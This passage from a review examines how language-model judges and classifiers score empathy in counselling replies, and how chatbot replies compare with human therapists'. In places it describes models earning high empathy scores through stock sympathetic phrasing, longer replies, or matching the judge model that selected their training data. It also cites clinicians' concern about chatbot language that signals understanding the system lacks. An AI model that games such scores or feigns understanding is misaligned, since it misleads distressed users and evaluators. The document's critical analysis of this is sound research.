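Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, trace these questions to the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, a manual for coding what counsellors and clients say. EPITOME's data are posts and replies from the discussion site Reddit and the peer-support network TalkLife. The public Reddit part contains 3,081 exchanges. Freelancers hired online trained for an hour, then labelled the exchanges and marked the words that justified each label. In the reply "I feel you. Are you okay?", the first sentence counts as an emotional reaction and the second as an exploration.

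Sharma's group used these labels to train a classifier. One part converts the original post into numbers, another converts the reply, and a further layer combines the two. For each component, the classifier outputs a level and the words that support that level. Unlike *Rate My Therapist*, it takes the message being answered as input along with the reply.

Some researchers add the three scores to give a total from 0 to 6, but the components do not necessarily measure one quality. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* scored about 120,000 therapist utterances and found that scores for interpretations and emotional reactions tended to rise and fall together, while scores for explorations varied largely independently. The study therefore analysed exploration separately from empathy.

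### One reply on two scales

EPITOME can give a high score to a reply that would score lowest on Carkhuff's scale. In the earlier example, a woman looks after her mother every day and resents the praise her brother gets for phoning once a month. She has said nothing about fear, but suppose her counsellor replies, "I'm so sorry, this must be frightening. I was just as scared when my dad was ill. Are you afraid of losing her?"

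The prompt in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* states what each EPITOME level requires. The table applies these requirements to this reply and to the one that scored level 3 in the earlier example.

| | "I'm so sorry, this must be frightening…" | "You do the work and he gets the praise. It annoys you, and you feel it shouldn't." |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 2: expresses concern and names an emotion | 0: expresses no concern of the counsellor's own |
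| Interpretations | 2: specifies a feeling and relates a similar experience | 2: specifies her feelings |
| Explorations | 2: asks a specific question that labels her experience | 0: asks nothing |
| EPITOME total | 6 out of 6 | 2 out of 6 |
| Carkhuff scale | Level 1: ignores her resentment | Level 3: interchangeable with what she said |

A careful judge might mark the first reply down, because the prompt defines interpretation as showing an understanding of the client's feelings. But under the level descriptions, more specific replies score higher, and accuracy is not mentioned. The descriptions are also ambiguous about emotional reactions. A strong reaction "explicitly specifies emotions", so a judge could give the second reply 2 points for the word "annoys", although it names the client's feeling and conveys no warmth from the counsellor.

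Frameworks also disagree about counsellors who mention their own lives. Under this prompt, a counsellor who relates a similar experience can earn full marks for interpretation. In Kumar and colleagues' Lend an Ear framework, supporters should avoid shifting the focus to themselves.

### Prompting a language model to judge

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an early example of a model judge in *PsyEval*, a set of tests for language models in mental health. They compared the scores GPT-4 gave on EPITOME's components with human scores on a small sample, found them close, and then used GPT-4 to score the rest.

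The 2026 study includes its full prompt, which tells the model to act as a professional evaluator of therapist empathy, defines the three components and their levels, and supplies the client's words and the therapist's reply. The model must write an explanation of up to 70 words that cites phrases from the reply, then give three scores. The researchers ran the prompt three times for each utterance and averaged the results, because the same model can give different scores to the same text. They found that simplifying the definitions reduced this variation more than adding detail to them did.

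In *PsyDT*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead used two scales from 0 to 3 to compare other models with one they had trained to imitate a single counsellor's style.

| Score | Emotional empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not perceive the client's feelings | Does not recognise the client's state of mind |
| 1 | Perceives them vaguely or inaccurately, with brief resonance | Recognises basic emotions, usually from obvious cues |
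| 2 | Perceives them fairly accurately, with some genuine resonance | Recognises some complex emotions and can infer intentions |
| 3 | Perceives them quickly and accurately, with deep, lasting resonance | Recognises subtle emotions and infers intentions accurately |

Unlike EPITOME's levels, these refer to accuracy, so the reply about fear should score low. But "resonance" means experiencing emotions similar to the client's, which a judge cannot observe in a written reply. Truax excluded it from his scale. The prompt also attributes all these abilities to "the evaluator", so a judge following it literally would grade its own empathy.

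Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as judges, giving them the conversation so far, a reference answer, a poor answer and the reply to be scored. The test conversations came from the same synthetic collection as their model's training conversations. If the reference answers also came from it, the judges were comparing each reply with the style the model had learned to imitate. Even so, their model scored only slightly higher than the general-purpose model it was built from, at 1.90 against 1.81 for emotional empathy and 2.13 against 2.09 for cognitive empathy.

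The score also depends on how much of the conversation the judge receives. In *CounselTraj*, Qi and Inaba (2026) had two model judges rate counselling models from 1 to 5. Their own model averaged 3.53 for empathy when the judges scored single replies to clients in published counselling dialogues. It averaged 4.81 for empathic understanding over whole conversations in which another language model played the client. The prompts and clients also differed, so the two figures are not on a common scale. Such scores are hard to interpret without the prompt and the material that produced them.

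Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, surveyed 21 systems and found that studies nevertheless tended to rely on a single empathy score that others could not reproduce. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) found that some papers gave thorough definitions of empathy based on theory, but others never defined it, used it interchangeably with sympathy, or nearly equated it with recognising emotions.

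### How well model judges agree with people

Kumar and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They took 50 conversations from each of four collections, including EPITOME's. Three experts in communication, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored the conversations from each collection on that collection's own questions. There were 21 questions in all.

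The main measure was weighted kappa, which squares each difference between two raters' scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. If the squared differences average 0.4 but would average 1.0 with the same scores paired at random, kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.0, or .60.

Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was .58 between pairs of experts and .60 between Gemini and the median of the three experts' scores. Kumar and colleagues concluded that model judges approach the reliability of experts. The comparison somewhat favours Gemini, because the median of three experts' scores contains less random error than a single expert's scores. If kappa behaves like a correlation and the median like an average, a fourth expert as good as the others should reach a kappa of .58 / √((1 + 2 × .58) / 3), or about .68, with the median scores, which is a little higher than Gemini's .60.

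The table gives the results for EPITOME. The column for a fourth expert uses the same rough formula, applied to the average kappa of the three pairs.

| Component | Pairs of experts | Expected for a fourth expert | Gemini and the experts' median | Crowdworkers and the experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | .35, .53, .56 | .59 | .64 | .70 |
| Interpretations | .26, .29, .62 | .51 | .59 | .37 |
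| Explorations | .74, .76, .84 | .84 | .76 | .51 |

Gemini did about as well on these three questions as another expert would have, since differences of this size mean little with 50 conversations. The experts agreed well about whether a reply explored the person's feelings, which often only requires spotting a question. They agreed much less about whether it showed understanding, the part of EPITOME closest to what Rogers and Truax meant by empathy. A model can therefore match the experts on understanding without measuring it well.

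EPITOME's classifier was trained on labels like those in the crowdworkers' column, and training on generous labels tends to produce generous scores. The crowdworkers found strong interpretation in 50 per cent of the conversations, while the experts found it in 20 per cent. In one exchange with a lonely person, a crowdworker gave top marks for interpretation and cited the words "I reconnected with an old friend". The experts gave a weak score and cited "Being alone is difficult".

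Gemini did worst on a question from Lend an Ear about whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. Its kappa with the experts was .17, compared with .35 to .51 between pairs of experts. This weakness is worrying in a judge of counselling, because dismissive replies are among those a service would most want to catch.

The three language models agreed with one another about as well as the experts did. The median Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was .60 for the models and .55 for the experts. But models trained on similar text may share biases, as human raters can.

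Experts' ratings can also differ from those of the person who needed help. For six questions, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had described their troubles. The median kappa with these ratings was .11 for experts and .33 for crowdworkers. The researchers suggest that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness. Still, the experts' low agreement fits the weak correlations between observers' and clients' ratings in human therapy, so a judge tuned to agree with experts may be a poor guide to received empathy.

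The 2026 study with the printed prompt compared six newer models with trained students, most of them studying psychology. Three students rated 50 utterances for each component, with intraclass correlations of .63 for emotional reactions, .76 for interpretations and .83 for explorations. These figures are for the average of three raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single student is about .37, .52 and .61.

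The models' agreement with the students, averaged over the three components, ranged from .70 for GPT-4o-mini to .84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers still kept GPT-4o-mini for the empathy scores and replaced it only for scoring clients' emotions. They warned that agreement with students does not show that the models would agree with clinicians.

### Replies in the wrong conversation

Human raters gave counsellors similar scores whether or not the raters could hear the client. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, ran comparable tests on software. For the first, they built a classifier that never receives the original post. It predicts the three levels only from how similar each sentence of the reply is to sentences that EPITOME's annotators had marked as empathic.

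The table compares it with EPITOME's own classifier and with always choosing the most common level. Each cell shows accuracy (the percentage of replies assigned the right level) followed by the F1 score, which here weights rare and common levels equally.

| Component | Most common level | EPITOME classifier | Classifier without the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 66, 27 | 79, 74 | 88, 60 |
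| Interpretations | 55, 24 | 84, 63 | 93, 63 |
| Explorations | 84, 30 | 93, 73 | 95, 61 |

The classifier given only the reply was more accurate on all three components, so most of EPITOME's labels can be predicted without the original post. But its F1 scores were clearly lower for emotional reactions and explorations, so it was worse at recognising their less common levels. The post may help with those levels, but the two classifiers also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the post's effect.

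In the second test, Lee and colleagues inserted empathic phrases where they did not belong. They added a stock phrase, such as "I know how you feel" or "What happened?", to each reply in 1,000 casual conversations and 1,000 exchanges about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system, then ran EPITOME's classifier on the result. It detected emotional reactions in 997 of the casual conversations and 992 of the technical ones, and explorations in 969 and 994. It detected interpretations in only 695 and 444, but these counts rose to 990 and 989 when the inserted phrase was always "I feel the same way".

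These results are strong evidence that the classifier responds to empathic wording regardless of what the other person wrote, but weaker evidence about how it behaves in counselling. It was trained on posts by people in distress, and its training data probably included nothing like a question about Ubuntu. Some of the labels are also defensible, since asking "What happened?" about a failed installation does ask about someone's experience.

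Lee and colleagues proposed a harder example for future tests, in which someone writes "I got promoted!" and receives the reply "That's terrible, I'm sorry." A model judge might well detect the mismatch, since it has learned from far more text than EPITOME's classifier, but the 2023 experiment did not include model judges. A better test for them would pair each counsellor's reply with a message from a different distressed client, because condolences for a promotion are too obvious a mismatch. The most useful replies to test would be those that sound suitable for any unhappy person, such as "That sounds really hard, and it makes sense that you feel this way." If these keep their high scores when the client's message changes, the scores reflect a sympathetic manner rather than an understanding of the particular client.

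### From ratings to outcomes

Papers on scoring software often justify it by the value of empathy in human therapy, but they use the evidence in different ways.

- Lee and colleagues cite Elliott and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis and Moyers and Miller's 2013 review for the statement that empathy is significantly correlated with counselling outcomes. This is accurate, although they do not mention that the correlation is .28.
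- In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, the researchers cite the same meta-analysis when they argue that empathy helps clients approach difficult feelings, which is not what it measured. They do not cite Rogers, Truax or Carkhuff.
- Qi and Inaba cite Rogers's 1957 paper as one basis for the qualities that their judges score. It supports the choice of empathy as something to rate, but provides no evidence that a model can rate it.
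- Jin and colleagues state that empathy improves treatment outcomes and give no source.
- Xie and colleagues cite neither the three psychologists nor a meta-analysis of outcomes. Their source for the two kinds of empathy is a 2002 paper in behavioural and brain science.

The connection with Truax and Carkhuff is therefore mostly indirect. Miller, who founded motivational interviewing, credits them with showing that researchers could define and measure empathy. EPITOME drew on a coding manual for motivational interviewing, and the 2026 prompt drew on EPITOME. The scale changed at each step, so a correlation between observers' ratings and outcome in the 1960s may not hold for the latest version.

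Researchers now also use software empathy scores as trial results. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise on simulated patients with or without automated feedback. Classifiers based on language models scored the counsellors' empathy. It fell by about half a standard deviation among those who practised without feedback, and the group with feedback ended up significantly ahead. The researchers suggest that the simulated patients reacted no differently to empathic replies, so the novices had no reason to keep making them. They justify training skills such as empathy by citing evidence that these skills strengthen the alliance and that the alliance predicts outcome. Because the patients were simulated, the trial could not test whether the training improved therapy outcomes.

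Developers validated the systems described here against human ratings, but none has been shown to predict whether clients get better. The 2026 study comes closest because it relates model-scored empathy to what real clients said next in 1,573 therapy sessions. After a more empathic reply, clients disclosed slightly more and expressed slightly more sadness, anxiety and fear. The therapist's behaviour and the other predictors together explained only 1.1 per cent of the variance in disclosure and 1.6 per cent in these emotions. The researchers call such responses "client outcomes", but a client who expresses more sadness in the next sentence may or may not be recovering. GPT-4o-mini scored both the empathy and the disclosure, which raises the same problem as having a client rate both the therapist and the result.

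Agreement with raters cannot replace this missing evidence. Suppose that a program's scores correlate .65 with observers' ratings, as in *Rate My Therapist*, and that observers' ratings correlate .25 with outcome, as in the 2011 meta-analysis. If the program's scores predict outcome only through what they share with the observers' ratings, they will correlate .65 × .25, or about .16, with outcome. But the two correlations alone allow any value from −.57 to .90, because the program may be measuring a part of the ratings that is unrelated to improvement, or something useful that the observers missed. The 2026 study likewise states that evidence of clinically meaningful change must come before its scores play any part in decisions about care.

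## How machine-written counselling is rated for empathy

ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, imitated a Rogerian therapist. Joseph Weizenbaum introduced it in 1966 to show that communication between people and machines was superficial, according to *To chat or bot to chat*, a paper on the ethics of mental-health chatbots. His assistant knew the program's purpose and limits but still began telling it personal things. Weizenbaum concluded that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". In the same year, Truax published his experiment with the client's words erased. Both the program and the experiment suggested that people can find a reply understanding without much evidence that anyone has understood.

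In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that verified physicians had answered on a public Reddit forum. Health professionals who didn't know the source of each answer preferred the chatbot's in 78.6 per cent of 585 evaluations, and also rated its answers as more empathic. But Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that the chatbot's answers were significantly longer, and the physicians may have been short of time. Later studies made the comparison fairer by asking people specifically for an empathic or therapeutic reply.

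### Therapists who knew they were competing

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, recruited 13 professionals, mostly clinical psychologists. Nine of the 13 had a background in couple therapy. The researchers wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and gave each professional nine of them and a month to reply. They told the professionals that their replies would compete with ChatGPT's. Each half of the professionals then voted for the best replies from the other half. ChatGPT 4.0 wrote several replies to each scene, and members of the research team chose the best.

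A panel of 830 members of the American public read the winning replies. For each scene, participants saw either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, chosen at random, and had to guess who had written it. They correctly identified therapists' replies 56.1 per cent of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2 per cent, only slightly better than chance.

They also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on five statements: that it understood the speaker, was caring and understanding, suited a therapy setting, was relevant to people of different backgrounds, and was something a good therapist would say. The total could range from 5 to 35. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.72 and the therapists' replies averaged 26.12.

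Hatch and colleagues call this a large difference, with a d of 1.63. The gap of 1.6 points is only about a third of a point on each seven-point item. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation, so its size depends on which standard deviation is used. Elsewhere in the paper, the model's predictions of the ratings have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. Dividing by that figure would give a d of about 0.5, a moderate difference.

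The total is also a weak measure of empathy itself. Only one of the five items asked directly about caring and understanding, and the items had an internal consistency of .94, so participants probably formed one general opinion of each reply. ChatGPT had another advantage, because its prompt contained long definitions of empathy, alliance and the other qualities, with instructions to optimise them. The therapists knew that the panel would judge these qualities, but the paper does not describe any similar coaching for them.

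### Selected writers and crisis-line volunteers

Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments with 556 participants that asked specifically about compassion. They wrote ten first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and had GPT-4 reply to each one five times. Participants saw a human reply and a GPT-4 reply to the same account, rated how compassionate each was, how well it reflected the writer's emotional state and how impersonal it seemed, then chose the better one.

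For the first two experiments, ten online participants wrote replies, and the researchers used those from the five whom a panel had ranked most compassionate. For the other two, five Toronto crisis-line volunteers trained to support distressed callers wrote the replies. The table gives average compassion ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, or the difference between the averages where the result depended on whether participants knew the source.

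| Experiment | Human writers | Source | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected online participants | Hidden | 54 | GPT-4 4.08, humans 3.50 |
| 2 | Selected online participants | Hidden | 98 | GPT-4 ahead by 0.65 |
| 2 | Selected online participants | Shown | 99 | GPT-4 ahead by 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Hidden | 126 | GPT-4 ahead by 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Shown | 121 | GPT-4 ahead by 0.38 |
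| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Shown | 58 | GPT-4 3.91, humans 3.41 |

Telling participants the source of each reply more than halved GPT-4's lead in both experiments that tested this, but the lead remained significant. In the third experiment, participants chose GPT-4's reply over the volunteer's 74 per cent of the time when they did not know the source and 62 per cent of the time when they did. GPT-4's lead was also larger for accounts of bad experiences than for good ones.

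In the fourth experiment, participants answered more detailed questions about the replies. They rated GPT-4's replies higher than the volunteers' by 0.24 points for understanding, 0.30 for validation and 0.55 for caring. The gap was smallest for understanding, the quality closest to what Truax meant by accurate empathy. Participants rated understanding by whether the reply paraphrased the experience, asked about it and expressed understanding, all of which a reply can do while being wrong about what the person feels.

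The writers were responding to written scenarios, so no real person could confirm or correct their replies. Hatch and colleagues' scenes had the same limitation.

Five volunteers are also a small sample of crisis workers. They normally help callers by telephone, where they can ask questions, so a single written reply does not test the skill they have practised. In a supplementary comparison, participants rated the selected online writers as no less compassionate than the volunteers, which suggests that the volunteers' training did not help them much with this task.

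In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 Americans offer support by text to a language model that played someone in trouble. The participants reported feeling empathy but often did not express it. About 22 per cent of their messages gave unwanted advice, dismissed the other person's emotions or turned the conversation to themselves. Participants who described themselves as empathic did not write more empathic messages than others.

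Some participants then received personal feedback from an automated coach between conversations. Of these, 21.6 per cent improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9 per cent of those who had no coaching. A language model scored the messages, but in a follow-up experiment independent human raters also tended to prefer the higher-scoring conversations. If a few minutes of feedback can raise scores this much, part of the gap between people and language models may come from people not knowing how to write a supportive message. A comparison with untrained writers is therefore weak evidence of how people would do after practice.

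### Choosing a person, preferring the machine's replies

The raters in these studies were observers. In the first experiment of Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants came closer to the recipient's standpoint by imagining themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose between two decks of cards labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", read a reply from the chosen deck, and rated it on a seven-point scale. The labels were accurate, as five undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies and ChatGPT-4o had written the others.

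The second experiment repeated the first with students. The third used situations and replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' research, including some by selected writers and crisis-line volunteers.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 152 | 196 | 195 |
| Choices of a human reply | 57.1% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
| Participants who mostly chose humans | 61% | 69% | 72% |
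| Participants who mostly chose AI | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| AI's lead in rated empathy | 0.89 (general quality) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| AI's lead in feeling heard | Included above | 0.84 | 0.21 |

Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. Participants had a mild preference for people. In the first experiment, the average participant picked about 11 human replies and 9 from ChatGPT, and a quarter of participants mostly picked ChatGPT. People may also choose for reasons other than the quality they expect. Someone may want a person to have read about their trouble, even if that person writes clumsily.

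ChatGPT's lead shrank by more than three-quarters in the third experiment, probably because the human replies were better, as the researchers suggest. The situations and the machine replies also changed, so better human writing may not be the whole explanation. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' observers had rated replies from the same research, which allows a rough comparison between observers and people who imagined themselves as the recipient. The machine led by 7 to 12 per cent of the scale's range among the observers when they knew the source, and by 3 per cent among the imagined recipients. However, the two groups differed in other ways, and the observers saw both replies side by side.

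Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, which complicates the paradox. Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of human replies with the same person's ratings of AI replies, so the result is not simply due to people who like AI giving generous ratings. But participants might have picked the AI deck when advice from a stranger seemed least useful, and those situations might have been easier to answer well. Other researchers have avoided this problem by assigning the source at random, but that method does not show which source people would choose.

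In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives for which they would like an empathetic reply, and to choose a human or AI source for each. Participants later received replies to up to two of their accounts. A different online participant wrote the human reply for each recipient, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies. Wenger and colleagues report the paradox in all four experiments, and *The AI empathy paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, reports that people chose humans 57 to 62 per cent of the time.

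Recipients also rated ChatGPT's replies higher for effort, by 0.61 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.78 in the second. In an interview for Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger said it was unclear whether people really perceived effort or were answering as if the program were human. In the second experiment, each extra point of perceived effort went with one extra point of rated empathy for human replies, but only 0.59 points for ChatGPT's. This fits the idea that people value a human reply partly because somebody put effort into it.

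### What a label changes

Experiments with false labels can separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of believing that a person or a machine wrote it. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), participants described a difficult situation they were facing, then rated a human or AI reply that was labelled truly or falsely. AI replies made them feel more heard and understood than human replies did, but an AI label lowered the ratings of either kind. When the labels were true, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and participants felt equally heard by humans and AI.

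Yin and colleagues' result is more relevant than a blind comparison to an openly automated service, whose clients will know that software is replying. It differs from Wenger and colleagues' results, in which AI replies scored higher even when correctly labelled. One possible reason is that Wenger and colleagues' participants had chosen the source of the replies, while Yin and colleagues' had not.

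The largest set of label experiments used only machine-written replies. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People rated a reply as more supportive and emotionally satisfying if they believed a person had written it. Some would rather wait for a human reply than take an immediate one from AI, even for days or weeks according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025).

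The effect of the label depended on the kind of empathy. In one of the experiments, the researchers prompted a model to write replies that emphasised understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, the label made almost no difference to replies that emphasised understanding, but a clear difference to the other two kinds. People seem willing to believe that a program has understood them, but not that it shares their feelings or cares about them.

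Rogers's definition of empathy is closest to the first kind, so knowing that the source is a machine may only slightly reduce received empathy in his sense. It may reduce perceived warmth more. His sixth condition requires the client to perceive both empathy and warmth, so it would be only half met if the client thought "it understands me, but it can't care."

Labels also affect observers. Hatch and colleagues gave their panel no labels, but the members' ratings were strongly related to their guesses about authorship. The table gives the average total out of 35.

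| | Participant guessed therapist | Participant guessed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist wrote it | 28.80 | 22.74 |
| ChatGPT wrote it | 29.97 | 25.50 |

Replies that participants attributed to a therapist scored 5.7 points higher on average than those they attributed to ChatGPT, more than three times the difference between replies the therapists and ChatGPT actually wrote. Among replies whose source participants guessed correctly, the therapists' scored higher, at 28.80 to 25.50. Hatch and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias against AI. But the guesses were not randomly assigned, and some participants may have concluded that a machine wrote a reply because they disliked it. Unlike the table, the experiments with assigned labels can separate these explanations.

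PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which participants read excerpts from three human and three AI therapy transcripts. They rated the AI transcripts as more empathetic and professional, until they learned that a machine had written them. With only three transcripts of each kind, the result could depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) also tested wording and label together, using relationship advice, in two preregistered experiments with 641 and 500 participants. Readers consistently rated advice by language models higher than human advice for overall quality, understanding, and "motivational empathy", which concerns care for the other person. The researchers do not list emotional empathy among the consistent advantages, so a general liking for the models' prose may not explain all of the ratings.

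### Longer and more formulaic replies

If people give higher ratings to longer replies, a model can outscore therapists simply by writing more. In Hatch and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's replies were 1.91 times as long as the therapists'. Caracena and Vicory's observers had shown a similar preference for longer replies when they rated human interviewers.

Hatch and colleagues tried to adjust for length in an analysis that used software, rather than the panel's ratings, to estimate how empathic each of the 36 replies was. ChatGPT's replies scored higher, with a d of 0.75 (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 1.40). When the researchers adjusted for length and for the numbers of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns, the difference fell to 0.25 (−0.73 to 1.18).

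The adjusted interval includes both zero and the original 0.75, so length and word choice could explain all of ChatGPT's advantage or none of it. Thirty-six replies are too few to estimate the separate effects of six features that tend to increase together. The outcome was also a software score, so the adjustment cannot show why 830 people preferred ChatGPT's replies.

Adjusting for length can also remove part of what the ratings are meant to measure. A counsellor needs more words to mention both a client's anger and the client's doubt about being entitled to it than to mention the anger alone. If the longer reply is rated higher because it covers more of what the client said, its length helps convey understanding. A fairer test would give people and models the same word limit and enough time to use it, though a model might still be better at making use of the available words.

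ChatGPT also used more nouns and adjectives than the therapists for a given length. Hatch and colleagues suggest that this may be because it put its replies in context better. It may equally have repeated more details from the scene, which is an easy way to sound attentive. Their analysis counted the nouns and adjectives but did not examine whether they added anything to what the client had said.

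The objection that replies are formulaic is harder to test by counting words. A model can produce a reply that names a painful feeling, calls it understandable and invites the person to say more, whatever has happened to them. Such a reply often deserves a decent score, because it does what textbooks recommend. A rater who sees only one may find it thoughtful, and can hardly judge whether a client who gets the same kind of reply twenty times might find it mechanical. Clients answer questions about this in the Relationship Inventory.

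Clinicians sometimes fault a chatbot for phrases that express understanding, so the same phrase could raise its empathy score in one study and be listed as a risk in another. The Ticker's *Research shows chatbots struggle to meet key ethical standards* describes a study in which three clinical psychologists reviewed transcripts of chatbot sessions and identified 15 kinds of risk. One was language that signals understanding when the system cannot interpret the person's emotions or situation.

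None of the three main studies of single replies tested whether a reply would keep its rating if paired with a different person's problem. Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked whether each reply reflected the writer's emotional state, but a general expression of sorrow does that for most accounts of bad experiences, the accounts for which GPT-4 had its greatest advantage.

### Rating whole sessions

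Few studies so far have examined whole sessions. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review published in August 2026, found only ten studies of language models in treatment support, and half used written vignettes. A session is a harder test than a single reply because the counsellor has to remember what the client said, recover from wrong guesses and decide when to stop reflecting and do something else.

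In an early comparison reported by Psychiatric News (2025), 75 professionals reviewed a session by a psychiatrist and one by ChatGPT-3.5 without knowing that AI was involved. Thirty-six per cent thought the psychiatrist had understood the patient's internal reality, and 19 per cent thought ChatGPT had. Reviewers also found that ChatGPT asked too few questions and that its empathy felt generic. These results contradict the studies of single replies, but the model was already old and the comparison involved only one human therapist.

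Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues studied many more sessions in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate distress each had one session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages. Dolan adds that a second model monitored the conversation and signalled when the chatbot should move to the next stage. The stages were building a connection, analysing the problem, trying a technique and closing.

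Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to judge human therapists. It covers specific techniques and general skills such as warmth and understanding. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies.

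The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills, including empathy, and worse on techniques. It had trouble identifying clients' central beliefs, guiding them to their own conclusions and adapting its methods to the individual. A program can therefore be rated well for empathy while failing to work out what a particular client needs. This casts some doubt on the view that empathy ratings measure understanding, because identifying a client's central beliefs also requires understanding.

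The comparison with human therapists depends on which studies supply the human scores.

| Human studies used for comparison | Number of studies | Chatbot's difference, d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.30 (significant) |
| High methodological quality | 6 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Medium methodological quality | 5 | 0.52 (significant) |

If all 17 studies were weighted equally, the average d in the remaining six, presumably of lower quality, would have to be about −1.2 to produce the overall figure. So the human therapists' overall advantage apparently comes from the lower-quality studies.

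Even the high-quality studies offer only a loose comparison, because different people rated the therapists and the chatbot. In the York study of counsellors, two groups of trained raters differed by nearly one standard deviation on the same excerpts, which is about three times the chatbot's overall deficit. Herbener and colleagues' raters also knew they were judging a chatbot, which could have lowered its scores. They read transcripts, although the scale was designed for audio and video. This could have shifted the comparison in either direction, since a transcript doesn't show whether a therapist's voice is warm or flat.

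The company Limbic avoided some of these problems in its study *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. In the study, 227 people had live sessions with a licensed therapist, an ordinary language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or the same model with Limbic's software for guiding its clinical reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians rated anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale without knowing the source. According to City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, the models with Limbic's software outscored both the therapists and the ordinary models.

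The same clinicians judged people and machines, so differences between groups of raters cannot explain the result. But Limbic sells the product that scored highest. The scale also measures competence in cognitive behavioural therapy as a whole, so a higher total could reflect greater empathy, better technique or both.

### A session with no people in it

The Therapist Empathy Scale, which observers use to rate whole sessions, has also become a target for training models. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3b-Instruct, to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people change how they relate to difficult thoughts instead of trying to get rid of them.

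Tahir had a large model, Mistral-Large, write 100 therapy transcripts, playing both client and therapist. He scored them for empathy and fidelity to the therapy, and kept the best 50 for training. He then trained one version of a smaller model to imitate the transcripts (supervised fine-tuning) and another to make preferred replies more likely than rejected ones (odds ratio policy optimisation, or ORPO). He tested each version with and without a step in which it wrote out its reasoning before replying.

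Each version then held 150 sessions with clients played by another model, GPT-5-mini. A version of Mistral-Large that Tahir had fine-tuned on human ratings scored the sessions. These are the average empathy scores, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.45 | 5.29 |
| Trained to imitate transcripts | 4.72 | 5.07 |
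| Trained with ORPO | 5.76 | 5.68 |

The model trained only to imitate good transcripts received lower scores from the judge than the untrained one. ORPO raised the average by about 0.3 points. But Tahir had selected the training transcripts partly for their scores on the same scale, and the judge was a version of the model that had written them. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a closer match to the responses that Mistral-Large rates as empathic.

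The simulated client affected empathy scores more than the therapist's training did. The version of the therapist explained 11.4 per cent of the variance in scores, and the client's profile explained about another 16 per cent. This does not bias the comparison between versions, because all of them met the same clients. However, a developer could raise a model's average score by testing it on easier clients, just as a human therapist's score may depend on the caseload.

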